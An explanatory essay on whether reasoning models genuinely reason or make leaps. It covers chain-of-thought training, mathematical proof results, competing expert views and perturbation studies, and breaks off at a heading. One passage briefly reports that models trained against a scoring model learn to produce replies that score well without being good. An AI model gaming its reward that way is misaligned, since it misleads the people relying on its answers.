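# Can AI Systems Make Logical Leaps? Reasoning Models, Their Marketing and Their Demonstrated Ability

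## What a reasoning model is, and what would count as a leap

A reasoning model is a large language model (LLM) trained to write intermediate text before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024, and AI companies now sell such models for mathematics, programming, scientific research and office work. Researchers disagree about what these models do when they "reason". Some think the models infer much as a person does, others think they retrieve and recombine what people have already written, and others think they search very widely and take small steps of insight along the way. As of 19 November 2026, the leading public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, in that order on a combined index of tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and Constantin's *‘3x the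 speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026).

### From predicting text to writing out steps

An LLM is a neural network, which is made of many simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and training consists of adjusting them. The network handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in some text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats these steps to produce an answer of any length.

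Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, uses the same task of predicting the next token, here in passages that people wrote. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this goes on for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples.

An LLM does "just predict the next word", but people often infer too much from this. The phrase describes the model's task and the form of its output, not what the network computes to make each prediction. For example, being able to do a sum makes it much easier to predict the last line of its worked solution.

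*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes a word problem that became famous in the field: a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more, so how many does it have? When the model answered directly, it gave 27. When the prompt included a worked solution to a different problem, about tennis balls, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed amount of computing per token, and a direct answer has to come in the next token or two. The natural explanation for the improvement is that each written line becomes input for the next prediction, so the network can use the 3 it has already written to work out the 9. Researchers doubt, though, how much the written steps contribute to the answer.

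Wei and his co-authors named the intermediate text a chain of thought. They left the model unchanged and added eight worked examples, written by hand, to the prompt. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) notes a forerunner of this method, which Nye and colleagues called "scratchpads". In May 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* showed that an instruction to think step by step could be enough without worked examples.

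For the next two years, models mostly worked through problems in steps only when someone asked them to, but o1 was trained to do so without being asked. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes the new models as a specialised extension of the old prompting trick, which seems about right. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits reinforcement learning, training in which a model's attempts are scored, with teaching o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when stuck.

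In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would show users a model-written summary instead of the raw chain of thought, and it listed competitive advantage among its reasons. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. Outside researchers who want to study a full chain therefore mostly work with open models, which tend to be smaller and weaker than the ones people are arguing about.

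### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

OpenAI only outlined how it trained o1. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a full training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The apple problem is enough to show how that method works.

The model first writes 16 answers to the question, each with its own chain of thought. They differ because software draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Suppose four give 9 as the final answer and the other twelve give something else. A simple program compares each final number with the known answer, without examining the working, and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It also gives a reward for putting the working and the answer between the right markers, but this reward cancels out if all 16 do that.

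Each answer then gets a score relative to its group, called its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and the denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. With four right answers in 16, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right answers slightly more probable and those in the wrong answers slightly less. A cap limits the effect of any one update, and a penalty discourages large departures from an earlier copy of the model. DeepSeek did this with 32 questions at a time, for 10,400 rounds.

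If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. Training of this kind strengthens what the model already gets right at least occasionally. It can still lead to progress on harder questions, because a model that has improved on easier ones may start to solve harder ones occasionally, and training can then strengthen those successes too. But the first success on any problem has to come from something other than the reward for that problem.

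A chain that reaches 9 through faulty reasoning receives the same +1.73 as a sound one. Training should favor sound reasoning in the long run because it gets more answers right, but the formula doesn't guarantee this in any particular case.

DeepSeek gave the model no worked examples at this stage, but the chains grew longer during training and came to include checks, reconsidered steps and alternative approaches. The pre-training text must have contained many examples of all three. The chains also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. For the released model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language because people prefer it, although this slightly reduced performance. Product decisions therefore partly determine how much a chain of thought reads like a person thinking.

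All this depends on the program that compares answers. A verifiable domain is a field where a machine can check whether an answer is right, such as mathematics problems with a definite result or code that has to pass a set of tests. No such program exists for general writing and advice, so DeepSeek trained a second model to predict which of two replies is better. Models trained against a scoring model like this learn to produce replies that score well without being good, so DeepSeek used it only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. The need for checkable answers largely explains why reasoning models have improved most in mathematics and code, and why most of the evidence about leaps comes from those fields.

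### What an agent adds

A reasoning model working alone has only its own text to work from. If it mistakenly writes that 23 − 20 = 4, everything after that builds on the error unless a later line corrects it.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and continue. The model writes a request in an agreed format, perhaps to run a program, search the web or change a file. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, carries out the request and pastes the result into the text, and the model continues predicting from there. A programming agent, for example, might edit the code, run the tests, read the error message and edit again. The error message is valuable because it is information about the world that the model did not generate.

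This makes it harder to say what deserves credit for a result. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that one straightforward reason the best systems work is the "normal" software that guides and verifies their output. An agent that makes a thousand attempts and uses a reliable checker to reject 999 of them can look inspired to someone who sees only the one that passed. The final result alone doesn't show whether the agent needed an insight at some point or only many attempts.

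### Three questions about one answer

People who argue about whether a model "really reasons" often don't distinguish between whether the answer is right, whether the model reached it by valid steps, and whether any of those steps was new.

A teacher asks four children to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The answer is 5,050. The first child adds them in order and gets the right answer by valid steps, but has no new idea. The second has seen the puzzle before and writes 5,050 without any steps. The third reckons that the numbers average 50, multiplies by 100 to get 5,000, and adds another 50 "for the one in the middle". Her answer is right, but her reasoning is nonsense, since the average is 50.5. The fourth has never seen the trick, but notices that 1 + 100, 2 + 99, 3 + 98 and so on all make 101, and that there are 50 such pairs. Her steps are valid and the idea is new to her, though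 it has long been in textbooks. If she then miscalculates 50 × 101 as 5,500, her answer is wrong, but her idea is still the best of the four.

A teacher who sees only the number 5,050 cannot tell these children apart. The reward in DeepSeek's training has the same limitation, as does any test that marks only final answers. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought from Google's 2022 model LaMDA that ended in right answers, and found that two had got there by coincidence.

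The second child is a pure case of pattern matching, which means producing an answer because the problem resembles training examples, without working out the steps that make the answer correct. Pattern matching comes in degrees. A child who remembers the answer for 1 to 50 and adjusts it by feel is doing something similar. Pattern matching works very well as long as the new problem resembles the old ones in the respects that matter.

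The first and fourth children are doing multi-step reasoning, which means they reach a conclusion through intermediate results, using each one to get the next. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines the term in nearly the same way, and adds that an LLM may do it explicitly, in a written chain of thought, or implicitly, inside the network, with no intermediate text. Neither definition requires the steps to be valid, but the one in Quanta Magazine requires "a sound conclusion" and steps that logically follow. By that stricter definition, the third child was not reasoning at all. Some of the disagreement over LLMs is about which definition of reasoning to use.

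A leap is a step to an idea that is neither routine for an expert given the problem nor already written down for it. This excludes long calculations that any specialist could have done with enough time, and it excludes looking the answer up. None of the four children made a leap, and most good reasoning, by people or machines, contains none. A system can therefore reason, and even win a gold medal, without making one. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed problems that need "novel insight" among the things most experts agreed AI could not solve. The mathematical proofs of the following months made that entry out of date, but we need a scale to judge how large the leaps in them were.

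### Combining, exploring, transforming

The usual scale comes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who defines a creative idea as one that is both new and valuable. She distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. The fourth child's pairs were new only in the first sense. That sense is nearly useless for an LLM, because its training text is so vast that hardly anybody can say what was new to it. Claims about leaps therefore have to rely on the second sense.

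Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes three ways of getting to a new idea. Combining joins familiar ideas that nobody had put together, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploring finds new ideas within an accepted style of thought, such as a chemical theory or a kind of music. Transforming changes one of the rules of the style, and her example is Friedrich von Kekulé's work on benzene. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring. Kekulé dropped that assumption and opened up the field of aromatic chemistry.

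A leap that joins known ideas for the first time is a recombination, which is close to Boden's combining. A leap that introduces an idea or framework absent from earlier work is a new concept, which corresponds to her transforming. Exploring is harder to classify, because much of it is routine for an expert and contains no leap, but some of it finds ideas where no expert would have thought to look. Boden points out that even Mozart, and Crick and Watson, spent most of their time exploring.

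Boden had already applied the scale to machines that made discoveries. From the 1970s on, Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues built a family of programs called BACON, which rediscovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from historical data. Critics objected that the programmers had told BACON to look for mathematical relationships, starting with the simplest, whereas the great achievement of Galileo and his successors was to ask whether nature followed any mathematical pattern at all. Boden agreed that the programs explored but did not transform, because people had "spoon-fed" them the questions, even though they found the answers themselves. The same objection applies to any LLM that proves a theorem somebody else thought worth proving.

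She thought combining would be the kind machines found hardest. A computer can join ideas at random forever, she wrote, but it lacked the worldly and cultural knowledge needed to tell the few good combinations from the rest. Pre-training on an enormous body of text supplies much of that knowledge, so there is reason to expect LLMs to do better at combining than her ranking suggests. Telling good combinations from bad ones is still a problem, though. A checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't judge whether anyone should care about it.

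Boden concedes that the scale has no sharp line between exploring a style and transforming it, because any change to the rules, even a trivial one, makes something possible that was impossible before. She would count small tweaks as exploring, and leave it to judgement in each case whether a change is superficial or fundamental. People can take a long time to make that judgement, and they get it wrong. For example, doctors reviled Ignaz Semmelweis for telling them that washing their hands would prevent childbed fever.

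## Three views of what the models are doing

All sides in this dispute agree that reasoning models get results. Kambhampati doubts that they reason in any strict sense, yet he told Quanta Magazine that "we are in wondrous times" when asked about the unit distance problem, a famous geometry question that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. The sides disagree about how the models reach their answers. One camp thinks the models retrieve, another thinks they reason, and a third thinks they reason a little and search a great deal.

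### Retrieval by resemblance

Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that a reasoning model performs "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. Ordinary retrieval, such as looking up a phone number, needs an exact match. A model instead turns text into embeddings, long lists of numbers that are similar for similar passages. A new question's embedding is therefore similar to those of many old questions, and the model produces the sort of text that tended to follow those questions, adjusted to the new details.

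On Kambhampati's account, writing 23 − 20 = 3 in the cafeteria problem helps because worked solutions in the training text often have a similar line shortly before a correct total, so writing the line makes a correct total more likely to come next. The natural explanation is instead that the model uses the 3 in its next step. Kambhampati compares a chain of thought to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the choice of words hardly matters as long as they help you recall something useful, although related words may work better.

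He has some evidence. In 2025 his lab replaced a model's correct chains with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. A model the lab trained only on correct chains still sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct answer. In 2024, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could substitute for a readable chain.

These findings are a problem for the view that the written text shows how the model reasons, but less of a problem for the view that the network reasons internally and the text is a poor record of it. The dots fit the second view quite well, because each extra token gives the network another round of computing, whatever the token is.

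Kambhampati also expects a limit, which he calls the inference horizon, beyond which a model's training no longer lets it follow a procedure step by step. Someone who knows the rule for long addition can add forty-digit numbers as well as four-digit ones, but someone who has only seen thousands of sums of up to six digits, and learned what the working looks like, will manage six digits, perhaps seven, and then go wrong. Seeing more examples with longer numbers would raise that limit but not remove it. Kambhampati thinks the models are usually like the second person, and that Apple's researchers reached the inference horizon in 2025 when the models' accuracy on their puzzles collapsed.

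Newer models seem to have pushed the horizon outwards, though unevenly. Their success is also a problem for the hypothesis. Unless someone specifies beforehand where the horizon lies, it can be moved whenever a model improves, and the hypothesis then rules out very little.

Kambhampati argues that a model can produce a proof nobody has written because its retrieval is only approximate. The model combines retrieved pieces into something plausible, and a check then shows whether the result works. This would explain why models have improved so steadily in mathematics and code, where there are plenty of written steps to imitate and a clear signal when the imitation succeeds.

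The mathematician Nestor Guillen holds a friendlier version of this view. *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026) treats LLMs as cultural technologies, a term for tools such as writing and libraries that pass on what people have worked out. He thinks mathematicians should feel communal pride when a new idea turns up in a model's output. In September 2026, while Guillen was finishing the essay, Tristan Buckmaster announced a breakthrough on the equations of fluid flow, made with Levent Alpöge, and OpenAI followed a day later with a related result from an internal model. Buckmaster gave considerable credit to the ideas of two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Guillen took this as support for his view. But human breakthroughs also build on earlier work, so the use of earlier ideas isn't enough by itself to distinguish retrieval from reasoning. It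 matters how much remained to be done once the borrowed ideas were in place.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who has worked on AI since the 1980s, worries less about what to call the process than about whether it is reliable. In her research, she found that reasoning models could do very well on a set of visual analogy puzzles by using "surface-level" shortcuts, which she describes as being right for the wrong reasons.

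The child who got 5,050 from a wrong average and an extra 50 shows why this matters. For the numbers from 1 to 200, her method gives 100 × 200 + 100 = 20,100, which is also right. It works whenever the numbers run from 1 to an even number, so a teacher could test her on many such sums without finding the mistake. But for the numbers from 11 to 110, she takes the average to be 60 and gets 60 × 100 + 60 = 6,060 instead of 6,050.

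Mitchell accepts that wrong reasons are sometimes good enough. AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the structure of proteins, relies on statistical associations that nobody can spell out, but biologists use it anyway because they can check its predictions in the laboratory. She is most concerned when nobody can easily check an answer, because the reasons behind it are then the only grounds for trusting it.

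### The argument from results

Sébastien Bubeck, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, dismisses this line of research. He told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong", that they came from a training quirk in models now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He finds it more productive to discuss what the models can do than to look for reasons why it shouldn't count. He thinks the model that solved the unit distance problem reasoned as a human would, and says anyone can see this by reading its chain of thought. However, OpenAI released only a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. Readers can use it to judge the mathematics, but not to see how the model originally reached the solution.

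The argument from results doesn't need that document. It starts from the fact that a long proof fails if any necessary step fails. Suppose that a system gets each step right 99 times in 100, and that its errors are independent. The chance of getting 1,000 steps right in a row is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or about 1 in 23,000. A system that only imitates the look of a proof should therefore break down somewhere in a long one. If it regularly produces long proofs that hold, something in it must be sensitive to whether a step is valid.

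By the autumn of 2026 there were many such proofs. In October, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), both of MIT, wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* that frontier LLMs had become able to do mathematical research that year. They said the models could produce a decent result, and sometimes an excellent one, in under an hour with little or no human help.

On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function closely tied to the prime numbers. They produced a formal proof of 17.4 million lines, written in a language such as Lean that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that a group of independent mathematicians used several different checkers to confirm that all the steps were valid.

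Aaronson (2026) used "stochastic parrots", a dismissive nickname for LLMs from 2021, in the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* to mock people who still thought the nickname was accurate. Many readers missed the irony and criticized him for insulting the models.

The choice of problem matters as well as the length of the proof. A company that tries its model on thousands of open problems and announces only the successes will have an impressive list, even if the model can solve only problems of some special kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued that it was reasonable to suspect this until November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. It therefore could not have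 been selected afterwards for happening to suit a machine.

Checking the proof in Lean makes it certain, but also makes its length less impressive. If the checker rejects each bad step as it comes, the system can try again, so even a fairly unreliable system can finish a long proof. Without a checker, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time would almost never complete 1,000 steps without an error. With one, it would need about 1,010 attempts in total, and a system that is right only 50% of the time would need about 2,000.

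A proof checker accepts any valid step, useful or not, so it can't show which steps to take. Litt (2026) points out in *A beginning for mathematics* that a computer or a monkey could start from the axioms and apply the rules of deduction forever, without regard to meaning. Every line would be valid, but hardly any would be worth reading. The achievement in a formal proof is choosing the steps that lead to the theorem from a vast number of valid ones.

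In the case of the Riemann hypothesis, it is hard to say who made the choices. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting that Alpöge, himself an expert, guided Claude repeatedly over months. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that Claude was far ahead of him near the finish, which leaves open how much he contributed before then. The reporting that Torres summarises contrasts his work with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results are less famous, but in one respect they are better evidence about the models, because no mathematician was steering between the question and the answer.

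Some critics reject the achievement on other grounds. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that standard, 17 million lines of Lean are not yet a proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on formal proofs, has likewise said that nobody yet knows why the theorem is true. This is a serious objection about the purpose of mathematics, but it has little bearing on whether the model reasoned, since a person could also reason validly to a true conclusion in a way that nobody else could follow.

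### People match patterns too

Another objection to the claim that models reason is that an LLM may solve a problem and then fail on another with exactly the same structure, which someone who had understood the first presumably would not do. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested this assumption about people in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*.

In one study, 142 people and 46 LLMs completed short everyday scenes by choosing between two words or phrases. In one scene, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. Nearly everyone gets this right, and so do the models. If the soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove, it should get colder, but both people and models often choose "warmer". People do much better when they are told that the soup got colder and have to choose where it was.

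A consistent mental model of soup and stoves should be enough to answer all three versions. Similarly, anything north of Ali is still north of him after he turns around. But people got 64% of such compass questions right when the thing was far away, such as a city, and 58% when it was nearby, such as a painting. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that people think of a map, with its fixed directions, when the question mentions a city, and of a room when it mentions a painting.

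Overall, the people got 71% right, DeepSeek-R1 got 90% and GPT-5.2 got 87%. Google's small open model gemma-4-12b got only 61%, but its pattern of errors was the closest to the human one. Its preference for the right answer rose and fell with human accuracy across the different kinds of scene, with a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match.

To check whether people made these errors because they weren't paying attention, Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of 70 people and later repeated the questions each person had got wrong. People tended to make the same mistakes again, and even to justify them.

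In the other half of the study, Studdiford and Lupyan looked inside the models. They changed one word of a scene at a time and found that some artificial neurons, the network's simple units, responded mostly to content, such as whether the object was a painting or a city. Others responded mostly to the structure of the situation. The researchers then disturbed each kind, measured how closely the models' answers still resembled people's, and found that the neurons that responded to content were responsible for most of the resemblance. They conclude that everyday reasoning about causes relies heavily on pattern matching in people as well as in LLMs.

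They mean something broader by the term than answering without working out the steps. A pattern in their sense can be quite abstract, and matching it can be a good way to reach a conclusion. They cite an earlier finding that people who can state the rule for even numbers still sometimes mistake 798 for an odd number, and that many who get it right nevertheless call it "less even" than 400.

The study undermines the common inference that a system can't reason if it performs unevenly on equivalent problems, because the same inference would show that people can't reason. It gives less support to the idea that the best models reason like people. The most human-like model scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the stronger models resembled people less. The study didn't intervene on the human participants' neurons, so its conclusion about people rests on their answers alone. Predicting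 what happens to soup is also very different from proving a theorem, which people do slowly, on paper, while checking their intuitions.

### Wide search and a weak nose

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, accepts that LLMs prove difficult things and asks what kind of difficulty they are good at. He posted *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) on 12 August 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced that it had solved ten major problems. He calls the results extraordinarily impressive, and says of one problem that he hadn't necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime. But he would have expected a flood of results if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, because they work so much faster.

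Gowers noticed that the most famous successes were nearly all examples or counterexamples. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every object of some kind. He doubts that LLMs simply have a talent for finding examples and counterexamples, because finding things is part of almost all mathematical research. Someone trying to prove a general theorem has to find the proof, and may first need to find a stronger statement that is easier to prove by induction, or an intermediate property that links the assumptions to the conclusion.

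Gowers's alternative starts from two strengths that hardly anyone disputes. LLMs know a great deal of mathematics, and they work fast enough that they can fail many times. This suits them to finding an example by running through the standard ones, building an object bit by bit, or showing that a random choice will probably work. Other methods depend more on judging whether an approach is getting anywhere, a sense he calls "nose". A mathematician may leave an object almost unspecified and gradually narrow it down to fit what the proof requires, try to prove the opposite and learn from how the attempt fails, or make a guess, work out what is wrong with it and make a better one.

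Nose matters more as problems get deeper. Suppose, for illustration, that every stage of a proof offers ten plausible moves. If the proof takes six moves, there are a million possible routes, and a computer can easily win by trying them all. If it takes 50, there are $10^{50}$, more than any computer could ever try, so broad search is hopeless without good pruning. A mathematician who can rule out eight of the ten moves at each stage still faces $2^{50}$ routes, about a thousand trillion. One who can cut the choice to an average of 1.2 moves faces only about 9,000.

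Gowers's evidence that the models lack nose comes partly from his own experience. When he discussed open problems with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro, it often suggested approaches that seemed promising until he thought about them carefully. It would also often report that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which sounded like progress until it had happened five times without bringing him closer to an answer. He also noticed that many other experts were amazed by the models' successes at first, but decided on a closer look that the approach was not very new and that a suitable expert could have found it with a small hint. Hint length, his informal measure of a proof's difficulty, is based on the size of such a hint.

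This is anecdotal, as he more or less admits, and hindsight makes most ideas look easier than they were. His explanation for the weakness is more interesting. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so the training text contains little about how to tell a good direction from a bad one. And a system that can explore bad directions and still succeed has little need to learn to avoid them.

The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks, because reasoning models learn from their own attempts, including many dead ends, as well as from published proofs. They could develop some sense of which approaches are promising that way, much as Gowers thinks people do, by doing rather than emulating. But his point about incentives applies directly to training such as DeepSeek's, where a chain of reasoning that hits five dead ends before reaching 9 gets the same reward as one that goes straight there.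 Gowers suggests penalising a model for exploring too many dead ends, to see whether it would then solve different kinds of problem.

Gowers expects LLMs to improve quickly and probably to acquire nose too. He would be convinced that they had if an LLM produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution to the cap-set problem. The problem concerns how many points a set can contain, in a certain kind of high-dimensional space, before some three of them fall in a line. The solution far surpassed the previous bounds, using a method unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying, and a burst of activity followed as others learned what the method could do. People have nevertheless twice reported him as a plain sceptic, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*.

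His position also went against his own research. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) explains that his group in Cambridge had been trying to get computers to prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it. By September he accepted that LLMs could clearly prove such theorems without those insights. He called this swallowing the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with enormous computing power tend to beat methods built on human understanding. OpenAI gives him free access to its models, often a few days early, but has never paid him.

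Both posts came before OpenAI's October release and the Riemann proof, which changed some of the facts he was explaining. The 377 results look a lot like the flood he had said was missing. The Riemann hypothesis is a general theorem, so the models' best theorems no longer fall short of their best counterexamples. A critic could go further and argue that the models must have a nose for promising routes, because a problem this deep has too many routes to solve without one.

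A defender of Gowers's view could reasonably reply that months of expert guidance are what one would add to a system that searched well but pruned badly. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist quoted in the reporting Torres summarises, said that the argument drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which fits a system whose strength is breadth. But the guidance may have been slight where it mattered most, and an argument that draws on so much may still have a surprising idea at its center. Nobody can apply the cap-set test until somebody identifies the ideas in those 17 million lines.

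Even if this is search, it can still be powerful. Brute-force search beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which had been hard to imagine earlier in the decade.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, sees a different gap, in theory building. This means creating the definitions and frameworks in which mathematicians work, including ones that make an old problem easy or suggest a new one worth asking. One would most expect new concepts to appear here. Li and Litt's *Daniel Litt* (2026), a summary of his September 2026 conversation with the investor Lisha Li, credits the models with long calculations, very wide searches and combining known methods, but lists intuition, creating theory and choosing good questions among their weak points. Litt was more cautious in his essay two weeks later, writing that AI systems "arguably" did worse than people at theory building, asking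 questions and explaining mathematics. He advised universities against planning around these weaknesses, because they might not last.

In March 2025 Litt bet, at odds of 3 to 1, that by 2030 AI tools would not be able to produce papers as good as the best few of 2025, working on their own and at a cost comparable to human experts. By February 2026 he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* recounts that he conceded that summer, more than three years before the deadline. His September essay assumes that systems better than people at most or all of mathematics will arrive soon. So when he says that models build little theory, he is describing the models of September 2026, not claiming a permanent limit.

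### Where the views part

The three camps disagree less than their tone suggests. Approximate retrieval, run a million times with a good checker, looks much like wide search. The camps still disagree about what happens in a single attempt and how much such attempts can achieve without a checker.

One way to find out is to alter the problems. If a model answers by resemblance, it should do worse when a problem is changed to look unfamiliar, even if the solution stays the same, and when a familiar problem is made longer. If it has worked out the method, neither change should matter much. The experiments with soup and paintings complicate this test because such changes make people less accurate too. Some loss of accuracy is therefore compatible with human-like reasoning, and a fair test would compare the model's loss with people's loss on the same changes. No strong prediction follows from Gowers's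 view unless the change creates more blind alleys.

A more direct test is to change the written steps. If someone changes the 3 in the cafeteria problem to a 5 and lets the model continue, a model that is using the number should add 6 and answer 11. If it still answers 9, then either the line was only a cue, as Kambhampati suspects, or the network had already worked out the answer internally and the written line played no part. Researchers would have to look inside the network to tell which. Either explanation would cast doubt on Bubeck's claim that anyone can see the reasoning by reading the chain.

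The size of the leap also matters. The retrieval account can explain recombination quite easily, since stitching means joining pieces that nobody had joined before, but a new concept would be much harder for it to explain. Gowers would be impressed by something in between, a proof whose method surprised the experts and then came to seem natural. Litt is looking for theories and questions as well as proofs. People can therefore agree on every detail of a proof and still disagree about whether it counts against their view.

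The camps also differ on how well the ability should carry over to long and messy work. In July 2025 Litt thought it obvious that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not clearly on the horizon. In remarks quoted by Willison (2025), he listed long context, long-term planning, consistency and unclear rewards among the possible obstacles to good mathematical research by AI, and said that many of the same things kept AI from doing other jobs. The proof came 16 months later, so AI had overcome some of those obstacles in mathematics. But Alpöge and Claude had an exact statement to prove and a program that could check every line. Someone rebuilding a company's billing system may have neither. If the models have learned to reason in general, they should still cope with much of that work. If they depend on familiar examples, or on making many attempts and discarding the bad ones, they should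 do noticeably worse as the examples run out and the checks become unreliable.

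## Whether success survives when the problem is altered

Researchers can alter a problem while keeping the reasoning it needs by changing the names and numbers, adding an irrelevant sentence, or using a bigger version of the same puzzle. In a multiple-choice test, they can replace the right option with "none of the other answers", so that a remembered answer is no longer on the list.

Accuracy may fall because the model was relying on resemblance to familiar problems, or because the altered problem is harder. Bigger numbers lead to more slips, an extra sentence can make a question ambiguous, and a bigger puzzle has more steps where an error can occur. These changes would affect people too, but the two best-known studies of this kind, both led by researchers at Apple, did not test people for comparison.

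### New numbers and small kiwis

By 2024, the leading models answered about 95% of the test questions in GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school word problems. The questions had been public since 2021, so the scores could partly reflect contamination, which is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and gave the new questions to 25 models. They also made versions with extra conditions, and versions with a statement that seems relevant but isn't. Some of the results, in percent correct, were:

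| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions lowered the small open models' scores by several points but barely affected GPT-4o's. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new ones, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a possible sign of contamination.

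However, a score on 100 questions is imprecise, because a model that can answer 90% of such questions will quite often score 87% or 93% by luck. Critics argued that the statistics should allow for this, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the differences are not significant under the critics' assumptions. The agreement between models adds little evidence, because they all faced the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, nearly every model would have scored lower on the new versions.

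Extra conditions lowered scores more. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A harder version adds a rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10, which lowers the cost to $18. Two such additions halved Gemma2-9b's score but did not lower the score of o1-preview, the early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. This is some evidence that training models to reason taught them to do so, at least for a few more steps of school arithmetic.

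The irrelevant statements lowered every model's accuracy. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The reasoning model o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Most models did no better on such questions after seeing eight worked solutions to other versions of the same problem.

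Some of these questions are less clear than the one about kiwis. In one, the task is to work out how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins, but the buyers plan to donate three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The donation is supposed to be irrelevant, but a reasonable person might assume it was mentioned for a reason. Another question is about the current price of school supplies and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The supplies cost $291, but o1-preview took off 10%, which is harder to excuse.

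These models are more than two years old, but irrelevant information still reduced accuracy in 2026. *Wrong and More Confident* (July 2026) tested 38 models on graduate economics problems. When the researchers didn't ask for an explanation, a red herring cut average accuracy from 55% to 44%. When they did, the published averages imply a fall from 62% to about 49%. Asking for an explanation was associated with higher accuracy, but it didn't make the drop smaller. Accuracy on the unaltered problems ranged from 27% to 83% across the models, so the averages could hide a much smaller effect in the best ones.

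### Apple's four puzzles

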